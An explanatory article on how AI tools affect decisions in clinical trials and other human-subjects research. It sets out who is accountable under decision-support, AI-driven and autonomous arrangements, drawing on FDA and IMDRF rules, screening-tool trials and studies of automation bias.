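# Decision support, AI-driven decisions and autonomous AI in human-subjects research: who is accountable for study decisions

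## Which decisions in a study can an AI tool affect?

Human-subjects research is systematic investigation, such as a clinical trial of a new drug, that obtains data from living people by intervention or interaction, or uses information that identifies them. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points in such studies, from finding candidates in hospital records to flagging side effects. Some AI tools affect study decisions, which are choices under the study's written plan (the protocol) that change what happens to a participant. A tool may inform the person who decides, set a default that a person reviews, or act before anyone has looked at the case. In each case, somebody should be accountable, meaning that they must explain the decision and bear its consequences, but it is often unclear who.

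In the United States, human-subjects research is defined in the Common Rule, a federal policy that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as any systematic investigation that aims to produce generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A trial that gives half its volunteers a new heart drug meets the definition, and so does a sociologist's series of interviews with night-shift workers, because conversation counts as interaction.

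AI has made it harder to tell what the definition covers. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting people in research, considered one such case in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). A researcher who characterises faces from images on websites never meets the people in them and may have no interest in any one of them. The committee saw no good reason to make reviewers ask whether such data are "about" each person. It also conceded that much AI research complies with the rules but does not necessarily protect people well enough.

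### How research differs from ordinary care

*The Belmont Report*, written by a US national commission in 1979, distinguishes medical practice, which aims solely at the well-being of the individual patient, from research, which tests a hypothesis to produce knowledge that holds beyond that patient. The two often happen at the same visit, and the report requires review of any activity that includes an element of research.

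The commission based its guidance on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed and voluntary consent, and protection for people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and maximise possible benefits. Justice requires that the burdens and benefits of research be distributed fairly. The commission derived three practical requirements from these principles: informed consent, assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of participants.

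A patient takes an approved drug for her own benefit, but a study participant accepts part of her risk for people who will have the disease later, and she may get a placebo or an extra biopsy that does nothing for her. The Belmont commission accepted that benefit to others can occasionally justify a risk by itself, so long as researchers protect the participant's rights. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), drug regulators' common standard for trials, sets a limit by placing participants' rights, safety and well-being above the interests of science and society. Its principles and first annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025. I think the two positions are compatible only if the hope of gaining knowledge can justify asking someone to take a risk, but not keeping her in danger once the risk proves larger than expected.

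Doctors also have less discretion in research than in a clinic, where they can depart from usual practice when they think it suits the patient. An investigator should follow the protocol and deviate only to eliminate an immediate hazard to participants, and she has to document every deviation. So if a protocol uses a tool's score to decide who enters the study or whether a dose changes, an investigator who distrusts the score in one case has less room to ignore it than she would in a clinic.

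An AI tool's error can harm participants, distort the study's results, or do both. A screening tool that wrongly passes a patient with failing kidneys may expose her to a drug that her body cannot clear, and it also adds to the data a person the protocol meant to exclude. A tool that misreads the final scans in the drug's favour may harm nobody in the trial, but it can make a useless drug look effective and so harm patients who are later treated with it.

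### One participant's path through a drug trial

Four parties share the decisions in a trial. The investigator conducts the trial at a site and is responsible for the participants there. The sponsor, often a drug company, initiates the trial, manages it and arranges its funding. The institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee, must approve the trial before anyone enrols and reviews it again as it proceeds. If the trial has a data monitoring committee, this independent group examines the accumulating data and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

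A 68-year-old woman with heart failure might be treated at a hospital that is a site for a trial of a new tablet. Her part in the trial would begin with recruitment, when someone decides which patients to approach. Recruitment is among the current uses of AI listed in the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which a task force of ethicists, IRB directors and company researchers wrote for IRBs.

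Staff then check her eligibility against the protocol's criteria. Much of the information they need is in free-text notes, which an ordinary database search handles badly. Unlu and colleagues built a tool for this job called RECTIFIER. It retrieves passages from a patient's notes, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) uses them to check the criteria. The review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* gives the tool's accuracy as 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, against 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. On whether a patient had symptomatic heart failure, the tool scored 97.9% and the staff 91.7%, or roughly one error in 48 judgements against one in 12. The gap was wider on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where the tool scored 0.924 and the staff 0.721. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is less easily inflated than accuracy when most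 patients fall into one category.

Cancer researchers have tried a more modest arrangement, in which AI helps a human reviewer pre-screen patients for clinical trials. Oncology News reports that this improved accuracy in a 2026 evaluation on existing health records (*Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening*). Parikh and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, still considered human oversight essential, and the approach has not yet been validated on patients being recruited for a trial.

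If the woman qualifies, she decides whether to consent, and her decision depends on what she is told. The investigator or a delegate explains the trial, answers her questions, and signs the form alongside her to attest that she agreed freely and appeared to understand. Research teams now use language models to help write consent forms and to generate answers to participants' questions, according to the MRCT Center. A fluent but wrong answer about a risk could undermine her consent without anyone at the site noticing.

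Allocation determines whether she gets the new tablet or the comparison treatment. Many trials leave this to chance because random assignment reduces bias in the comparison. *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists assigning participants to groups as an example of AI use. (The title follows an executive order under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI.) A tool that assigned people by predicted benefit could bring back the bias that randomisation reduces, unless the study design corrected for it.

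The protocol fixes the participant's dose, or the rules for changing it, and a qualified physician on the trial team is responsible for medical decisions about her. The MRCT Center's framework lists "treatment decisions" among the things that AI can assist with in trials. That would cover dose, but the framework gives no example of a trial in which an AI tool set one.

While she takes the tablets, the investigator monitors her safety. He must immediately report any serious adverse event, such as a death or an unplanned hospital stay, to the sponsor, and assess whether the drug caused it. AI can help detect adverse events, a use that is also on the MRCT Center's list. A missed event can affect her immediately and everyone else on the drug soon afterwards.

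Outcome scoring turns what happened to a participant into data. If a participant with heart failure is hospitalised, someone has to judge whether heart failure or a chest infection was the cause, because only one of those may count as an outcome. Trialists call this adjudication. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, lists it among the tasks for which AI methods offer "powerful tools", along with patient selection, data collection and analysis.

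She may withdraw at any time, without penalty and without giving a reason, and the protocol may also set conditions under which the investigator takes her off the drug. Neither the MRCT Center nor NIH lists a tool that makes this decision. But AI limits what withdrawal achieves, because nobody can remove her data once developers have built them into a model. The MRCT Center wants consent forms to make clear that researchers may keep her data for future algorithm development even if she leaves.

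The last decision, whether to stop the trial, affects every participant at once. The sponsor can end it, the IRB can suspend its approval, and an investigator can pull out. AI tools can affect this decision indirectly, by detecting adverse events or signs that the drug works. There will not always be an independent committee to weigh these findings. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research without prior consent. For other trials, the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), gives sponsors non-binding advice on when to have one.

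### AI as the intervention and AI in research administration

All of these uses help run a trial of something else. In other studies, researchers test the AI itself on participants. The MRCT Center calls the first use *AI in the administration of research* and the second *AI as the intervention*.

Heart screening is a clear example of the second. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* is a review of randomised trials in adults with no known heart failure. In the intervention group, an algorithm analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, the standard tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart was pumping out too little blood with each beat, and the patient's clinician received the result. The comparison group had the usual reading without AI. The main outcome was the share of patients who received a new,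 ultrasound-confirmed diagnosis within 90 days.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* concludes that AI "consistently improved diagnostic rates" in seven trials of early detection and prevention. One of the seven, by Hill and colleagues, does not clearly support that conclusion. It covered 23,745 participants at six primary care clinics in England and used machine learning to select people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, for testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk participants in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.73). The rate was 9.41% among those in the AI group who took the test, but this is weaker evidence for the tool because people who turn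 up for a test are not a random sample of those invited.

A trial that tests an AI tool counts the tool's successes and failures. When AI only helps to run a drug trial, the investigators are measuring the drug, and perhaps nobody is measuring the tool. The MRCT Center observes that administrative uses could fall outside the IRB's review. But an administrative tool can still affect a patient's body, for example by wrongly admitting her to a drug trial.

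The same AI tool can help administer one study and be the intervention tested in another. RECTIFIER screened patients for a heart-failure trial, which is an administrative use. Its developers also tested the screening itself in a randomised study of 4,476 patients within a heart-failure trial, where the tool was the intervention (Physician's Weekly, 2025). AI-assisted screening raised the rates of eligibility determination and enrolment over manual screening. Three of the researchers disclosed recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment*, so replication by an outside group would be useful.

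NIH and the MRCT Center also draw this boundary differently. NIH asks whether the study evaluates the AI. If a trial merely uses an existing image-analysis tool for diagnosis, NIH classifies this as use of an existing model. The MRCT Center's definition of AI as the intervention is wider and includes a tool that directly influences the treatment under study so as to change the participant's condition. The same image-analysis tool could count as part of the intervention if its reading determined a participant's treatment. The wider definition seems better for participants, because a wrong reading changes their treatment whether or not anyone is studying the tool.

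## How are the three categories defined, and where do they come from?

The three categories differ in what a person does between an AI tool's output and its effect on a participant. In decision support, a person makes the decision, using the output as one input among others. In an AI-driven decision, the output is the default, and a named person reviews it and can change it before it takes effect. With autonomous AI, the output takes effect before anyone has reviewed the individual case.

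No research-protection rule appears to define these categories. In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) reviewed 94 sources, including laws and regulators' guidance, on AI used to run trials. They describe the ICH E6(R3) guideline as technology-neutral and conclude that there is not yet a widely adopted standard for qualifying such tools for use.

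Much of the vocabulary comes from medical device regulation, where "inform", "drive" and "autonomous" have specialized meanings. An ethics committee may therefore misunderstand a sponsor who says that a tool "drives" a decision.

### The device regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) offers a common way to describe how much depends on the accuracy of medical software. It covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a phone app that assesses a mole. The manufacturer states how significant the software's information is to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is, and these two answers determine the software's place on a grid.

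Software "informs" clinical management if its output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action. It might list treatment options or collect a patient's data in one place. Software "drives" clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of a disease or helping a doctor use a drug safely. Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action to deliver therapy or detect a disease.

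A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. A condition is serious if accuracy is still very important, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but treatment is not normally urgent. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. The grid combines the two scales into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

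| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

"Drive" on this grid refers to how much the information matters to what happens next, not whether a human reviews it first. Two of IMDRF's own examples show the difference. Software that analyses brain scans in acute stroke, so that the right treatment can start quickly, is in category IV, although a doctor would normally make the treatment decision. An app that detects interrupted breathing through a phone's microphone and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper, with no human review, is in the lower category III. This order makes sense as a ranking of stakes, because a stroke is more dangerous than a night of poor breathing, but ranking the two tools by how independently they act would reverse it.

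IMDRF's list of influences on patient safety includes how far users rely on the output, whether they can detect an error, and how transparent the software's methods are. IMDRF nevertheless decided that transparency should not affect the category. The user's chance of catching a mistake affects the category only indirectly, through the definition of a serious condition, which assumes there is enough time to notice a bad recommendation. The document also excludes software that controls a hardware medical device, such as a program that runs an infusion pump, so it does not cover some of the clearest cases of autonomous action.

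### Degrees of autonomy

IMDRF addressed autonomy directly in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the 2014 grid without replacing it. EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, said in its comments that some readers had taken the draft for a replacement, and proposed a sentence to rule that out. The final version includes such a sentence.

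The 2025 document describes four degrees of autonomy:

- **Non-autonomous:** a user considers the output when making a decision.
- **Supervised:** the output affects the next clinical step without anyone's approval, but a user watches and can intervene or stop the device.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a user only in some cases. For example, the software may filter out normal findings by itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician.
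- **Autonomous:** the output affects the next step with no user intervention.

These degrees only partly match the three categories. The non-autonomous degree covers both decision support and AI-driven decisions, because IMDRF does not distinguish a doctor who writes the decision herself from one who starts with the software's answer already filled in. A supervised output can take effect before anyone approves it, although the name suggests an AI-driven decision. If the supervisor has not looked at the individual case by then, the tool is autonomous AI, however closely she watches the system as a whole.

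Conditional autonomy is probably the easiest kind to overlook. IMDRF gives the example of software that searches health records for people with prediabetes. Clinicians review everyone who scores above a threshold but are not told about anyone below it. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because routine care offers other chances to spot the condition, but it accepts that a patient the software misses could be harmed much later. A trial recruitment tool with the same design would be decision support for the patients it listed and autonomous AI for everyone it left off. Wójcik and colleagues observe that these missed candidates are largely invisible.

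How autonomously a model acts is also separate from whether it learns during a study. A locked model stays fixed during the study, while an adaptive one changes as it receives data. IMDRF distinguishes software that updates itself from software whose updates the manufacturer or user controls, and treats this as separate from the degree of autonomy. A model that withholds a drug without human approval can therefore be locked, and one that only gives advice can be adaptive.

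### When US law exempts decision support

US device law asks whether the FDA should regulate a piece of software as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

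1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
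4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she need not rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. Algorithms that screen electrocardiograms for a weak heart fail criterion 1 for the same reason.

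Criterion 3 excludes software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement. It also excludes software that advises patients or their carers, because the law refers only to health care professionals.

The FDA recommends that developers who want to meet criterion 4 explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and validated it. The explanation should let doctors judge whether the underlying data represent their patients. The output should also alert them to gaps in a patient's record, such as a missing test result. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time for an independent review. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

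Criteria 3 and 4 come close to the definition of decision support, but they concern what the developer intends and provides, whereas the three categories depend on what happens at the study site. For example, a hospital could buy software that explains every recommendation well but give its staff only ten seconds per patient to read the explanation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, and replaced that version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

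Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance within the same overall approach, and Cooley calls the updates incremental. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it held back innovation and imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The FDA has only partly addressed their objections. Software with a single output still fails the statutory test under the FDA's reading, and the concession is in non-binding guidance, which the agency can revise without new legislation.

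The FDA's paired examples give a good idea of where the line falls:

| Enforcement discretion | Still under active oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
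| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The type of data and the time available decide most of these cases, but we cannot infer from either whether a doctor will question the answer. A single recommendation is also the output that most easily becomes a default, so the January change probably removes some AI-driven decisions from active device oversight. If a trial adopts such a tool, the sponsor, the investigator and the IRB cannot assume that the FDA has examined it.

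The FDA's position on the international documents is slightly inconsistent. It withdrew its own guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Yet its 29 January guidance still lists IMDRF's document of the same name among the policies it intends to be consistent with, and refers readers to the 2014 grid on risk categories. IMDRF made clear when it published the grid that it has no regulatory force of its own.

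### A working test

The device rules cover other questions, so a study team needs its own way to tell which category a tool belongs to. It can mostly do this by asking four questions.

The three categories differ in what happens if nobody acts on the AI's output. If nothing follows, the tool is decision support. If a proposed action waits for a named person to confirm it, the decision is AI-driven. If the action goes ahead, the AI is autonomous. Applying this test shows that some arrangements are less safe than they look. For example, if a dose change takes effect after four hours unless a doctor objects, the change is autonomous every time she fails to open the message, even if the protocol describes her as the reviewer.

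**Can the human see the basis for the output?** A reviewer who receives a risk score without the blood results behind it can approve the score but has little to check it against.

**Is there time to intervene?** IMDRF suggests asking whether users have adequate time to review the basis for an output, and whether alerts come so often that people stop noticing them. A doctor with forty alerts to clear before her clinic opens may well approve them all. If she lacks either the time or the information to disagree, a decision classified as AI-driven is nearly autonomous in practice.

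A person can override the tool only if the software allows it and they have the authority to do so. A study nurse may see that an alert is wrong but have no power to change the dose. The protocol can also take away an override that the software provides, if it requires the site to follow the score.

### One safety alert, set up in three ways

Suppose the new tablet in the heart-failure trial can raise a participant's potassium, which can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm. A model uses each participant's blood results and symptom diary to estimate the chance of a dangerous rise over the next week. The site could connect this model to the trial in three ways.

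With a dashboard, the site displays the estimate beside the blood results, and the investigator considers both when she reviews the participant. With a draft order, the software drafts an instruction to suspend the tablet when the estimate is high, and the investigator must confirm, amend or reject it. With a locked dispenser, the participant's electronic pill box withholds the next tablet when the estimate is high, and the investigator receives a notice afterwards.

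| | Dashboard | Draft order | Locked dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The participant keeps taking the tablet | The order waits and she keeps taking the tablet | She misses the tablet |
| Can the human see the basis? | Yes, beside the estimate | Yes, if the order includes the blood results | Only after the dispenser locks |
| Time to intervene | Until the investigator's next review | Until the next tablet is due | None before the first missed tablet |
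| Who can override | The investigator, who forms the decision herself | The investigator, before the order takes effect | The investigator, after the event |
| Category | Decision support | AI-driven decision | Autonomous AI |

The model and its error rate are the same in each case, but giving it more autonomy can leave the participant better or worse off. If the alarm is false, the dispenser withholds a tablet she may need, whereas an attentive investigator would reject the draft order. If the alarm is correct and the investigator is away for the weekend, the dispenser protects her, whereas the draft order goes unread.

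The device rules would sort the same arrangements differently. The 2014 grid would put both the dashboard and the draft order in category III, because they "drive" the management of a critical condition. The dispenser would count as treatment, in category IV, unless the pill box were a medical device, in which case the grid would not apply. Under the FDA's criteria, the dashboard has a reasonable claim to exemption, because laboratory results count as medical information and the investigator can check them. The draft order would depend on enforcement discretion, which would apply only if suspending the tablet were the one clinically appropriate option. The dispenser fails criterion 3 because it replaces professional judgement. If the model predicted a dangerous rise within 24 hours instead of a week, even the dashboard would probably lose its exemption.

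The table leaves out the case where the estimate is low, so the software prepares no order and the dispenser stays open. If the investigator looks only at the alerts, the software alone has decided that the other participants need no attention. It is then acting as autonomous AI for those participants, even though its draft orders for flagged participants are AI-driven decisions. The site can prevent this by having someone read all the blood results on a schedule, but that reduces the labour the tool saves.

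### Why autonomy alone does not rank risk

The category describes a human's role in the decision but not how much harm a wrong output could do, so Wójcik and colleagues assess a tool's autonomy and its impact on the trial separately. Their framework is for study sites and covers AI used to run a trial, not AI that the trial is testing.

| Axis and level | Example | What the site should have |
|---|---|---|
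| Autonomy 1: administrative support | Summary of a protocol | Human review and version control |
| Autonomy 2: decision support | List of potentially eligible patients | Documented final human decision, validation, override rule |
| Autonomy 3: semi-automated | Prescreening with rules for referring cases to staff | Written procedure, thresholds, audit trail, escalation route |
| Autonomy 4: autonomous action | Including or excluding a participant without review | Generally not recommended for critical tasks |
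| Impact: low | Scheduling, internal summaries | Light human review |
| Impact: moderate | Prescreening lists, alerts about site performance | Documented human decision, validation |
| Impact: high | Eligibility support, consent communication, safety triage | Validation, audit trail, explicit oversight |
| Impact: critical | Autonomous inclusion or exclusion, decisions on reporting serious adverse events, outcome adjudication | Generally not for AI without exceptional justification |

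Consent material best illustrates why both axes, autonomy and impact, are necessary. Wójcik and colleagues place AI-generated consent and education material at the lowest level of autonomy because the software only drafts text. They rate its impact as high because a wrong sentence about a side effect could lead someone to join a trial they would otherwise have refused. AI-assisted data cleaning has more autonomy, at level 3, but only moderate impact. A site that ranked tools by autonomy alone would supervise data cleaning more closely than the material it gives participants.

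Impact on the trial also differs from the clinical stakes that the IMDRF grid measures. Software that adjudicates outcomes would rank low on that grid, if it counted as medical software at all, because nobody treats a participant based on its decisions. Wójcik and colleagues put adjudication in their critical class, which is better for research because the trial's result depends on those decisions.

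Risk can even differ between two errors by the same tool at the same level of autonomy. If a recruitment tool overlooks an eligible patient, the trial loses a recruit and the patient loses the chance to take part. If it passes an ineligible patient and the site enrols her, she may take a drug that is unsafe for her, and the site has committed a major protocol deviation.

In its 2025 document, IMDRF suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors, because there is no broad agreement on how to calculate that probability. If a study team assumes that the tool will be wrong at some point, the risk depends on how bad the result would be and whether anyone would catch the error in time. The tool's autonomy mainly affects whether anyone would catch the error in time.

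The site-level framework's two axes, autonomy and impact, overlap. Help with an eligibility decision counts as high impact, but the same decision without review counts as critical, so the impact rating partly depends on autonomy. The required level of control is meant to depend on how the two axes interact, but the framework lists requirements for each axis separately and does not give a rule for every combination. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is unvalidated and that they developed it without consulting site staff, sponsors, monitors or regulators, or testing it with them.

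They also consider the strength of the evidence before recommending how to use a tool. On their scale from 0 to 8, recruitment and eligibility tools scored highest, at 6. No use reached the top band of 7 to 8, which requires prospective or real-world testing inside an operational workflow. Safety surveillance scored 4, largely because the evidence comes from drug-safety databases and reviews instead of live trials. They would therefore allow controlled pilots of eligibility tools with mandatory human verification, and would limit safety tools to setting priorities for a physician's review. They recommend against autonomous action on eligibility, safety reporting or outcome adjudication.

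By these standards, the locked dispenser would need exceptional justification. The dashboard only displays a number, but it is also a high-impact tool because it supports decisions about safety. It would therefore need validation, an audit trail and explicit oversight.

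## What can go wrong when AI only informs a human decision?

With the potassium dashboard, the investigator makes every decision herself, so a trained person with a duty to the participant can disregard a wrong estimate. That makes it look like the safest of the three arrangements. Its safety depends on her seeing the cases that the tool gets wrong, recognising the errors, and still making the decision herself after months of routine use.

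Trial screening, which Wójcik and colleagues consider the most mature use of AI at trial sites, is a good place to test the presumption.

### A randomised trial of AI-assisted screening

Unlu and colleagues published their randomised trial of RECTIFIER, the language-model screening tool, in *JAMA* in February 2025. They were recruiting for COPILOT-HF, a study of how best to get people with heart failure onto the medicines that guidelines recommend. *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy* describes the study's two groups: one gets education first and, three months later, a remote clinic to adjust their medicines, while the other gets both at once.

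The registry record, Mass General Brigham's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, describes a database query that picks out patients with a documented diagnosis of heart failure, a recent measurement of how well the heart pumps, and a visit to one of the hospital group's clinicians in the past two years. The researchers then randomly assign these patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. In the manual group, study staff read the charts. In the AI group, RECTIFIER assesses each chart, and staff then do an "abbreviated final review".

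Staff telephoned those of the 4,476 patients who were found eligible, without knowing which method had identified them, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was the time to determine eligibility. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, which roughly means that staff found eligible patients in the AI group at 1.78 times the rate in the manual group. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

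These results are about speed more than accuracy. Patients were assigned at random, so the two groups should have contained about the same share of eligible people. Staff in the manual group may not have reached many of their eligible patients before the study ended, or may have read the charts and missed them. The AI-assisted method may also have wrongly judged some people eligible. Of the people it found eligible, 7.6% went on to enrol, compared with 6.7% in the manual group, which is weak evidence against such errors.

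Mass General Brigham describes staff review only for charts that RECTIFIER assessed as eligible. If nobody opened the other charts, RECTIFIER made the final decision for the patients it rejected and was autonomous AI in those cases.

### The eligible patient whom nobody reviews

A screening tool's mistake is harder to catch when it rejects an eligible patient than when it passes an ineligible one. If the tool passes an ineligible patient, the chart reviewer, the caller or the investigator who obtains her consent may notice before she takes part. None of them sees a patient whom the tool wrongly rejects. She never learns that there was a trial, so she cannot complain, and her entry in the screening log looks like any other exclusion.

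*Translating evidence into practice* offers a small but direct estimate of how often this happens. It compared an adapted version of TrialGPT, another language-model screening tool, with an expert reference for 149 patients. The tool found nine of the 11 patients who were truly eligible. Its sensitivity, the share of eligible people found, was therefore 81.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52.3% to 94.9%. Sensitivity is more useful here than accuracy, which was 96.7%, because a program that rejected all 149 patients would still have been 92.6% accurate.

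Other tools seem to have a similar weakness. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.80 for finding facts in patients' records that match a trial's criteria. The tools therefore missed about one relevant fact in five, though a single missed fact will not always change whether a patient is judged eligible.

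People miss eligible patients too, possibly more than AI does. In a subset of 55 patients that included all 11 eligible ones, manual screening found only four of the 11. It wrongly passed one ineligible patient, and TrialGPT passed three. A site that rejected TrialGPT to protect eligible patients would have missed more of them. Eleven patients are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with what Unlu and colleagues found.

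Even if AI reduces the number of people missed, it may change which people are missed. Human mistakes presumably vary with the reader and how tired she is. A tool tends to repeat its mistakes on similar notes at every site that uses it. If those notes belong disproportionately to one group of patients, that group loses access to trials, and the results become less informative about treating its members. The Belmont principle of justice applies to both losses. In COPILOT-HF, missed patients lost something fairly concrete, since both trial groups were due to receive help with medicines already known to work.

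AI screening may miss eligible patients whose records are thin or not in English. Wójcik and colleagues observe that developers built and evaluated several leading matching tools mostly on English-language records. The initial database query can also exclude patients before the AI runs. For example, it would probably miss a woman whose heart scan is on file only at a hospital outside the group. Because the query came before randomisation, the comparison between the two screening methods could not show its effect.

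Unlu and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the race, gender and ethnicity of the people enrolled through each method, and found no significant differences. But only 54 people enrolled, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference. It also left out the people who matter most here, the eligible patients whom nobody called.

To find those patients, a site has to read a fairly large random sample of the charts its tool rejected. If staff read 100 rejected charts and find no eligible patients, the true share could still be about 3%, or 54 people among 1,800 rejected charts. Comparing misses between groups of patients would take an even larger sample.

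A tool can also pass its doubtful cases to a person. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes software for early-stage cancer trials that sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. It emails the investigator when information is missing or unclear, then reclassifies the patient using the reply. The developers have tested it only on synthetic cases. It should help patients with gaps in their records, but it will not help when the model confidently misclassifies a patient whose notes are complete.

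### Automation bias

Human review also fails when the reviewer sees a wrong output and accepts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. In a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions reduced very experienced readers' accuracy on mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI product, whereas more recent experiments have used working software.

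In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of the pills in filled bottles with reference images, and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 tasks alone and 100 with AI help, in random order. Half the pharmacists saw only the software's assessment of whether the pills matched on features such as colour and imprint (the "black-box" display). The other half also saw a chart showing the certainty of that assessment. The model is normally 98.46% accurate, which would have produced too few errors to measure, so the researchers selected tasks so that its advice was wrong in 18 of every 100.

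The table shows the share of decisions the pharmacists got right. The last column gives that share when they worked without AI on the same kind of bottle (correctly or wrongly filled).

| The software's advice | Black-box display | Display with uncertainty | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correctly filled bottle (right) | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Reject a wrongly filled bottle (right) | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
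| Reject a correctly filled bottle (wrong) | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| Accept a wrongly filled bottle (wrong) | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |

Across all tasks, pharmacists decided correctly 91.3% of the time alone, 93.1% with the uncertainty display and 94.2% with the black-box display. AI help therefore improved accuracy on average, even with an inflated error rate. But accuracy fell when the AI told pharmacists to reject a good bottle. Some of that drop may have another cause, because the tasks with and without AI used different medications, and the ones that confused the software may also have been harder for people.

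The most dangerous error is accepting the wrong drug, but the experiment provides little evidence about it. Only two of the 100 tasks with AI help included advice to accept a wrong drug, so each group made about 30 such decisions. The reported rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty "acted as a safeguard" against this error, but a difference of two decisions is too small to support that conclusion.

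Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analysed the pharmacists' eye movements in the same experiment. The pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right. Many of them apparently noticed a problem and looked again, so carelessness does not fully explain their mistakes. Tsai, Kim and colleagues favour the simpler display because the uncertainty chart may overload the user. Two papers on the same 30 pharmacists recommend different designs, so a sponsor should not assume that displaying a model's confidence solves the problem.

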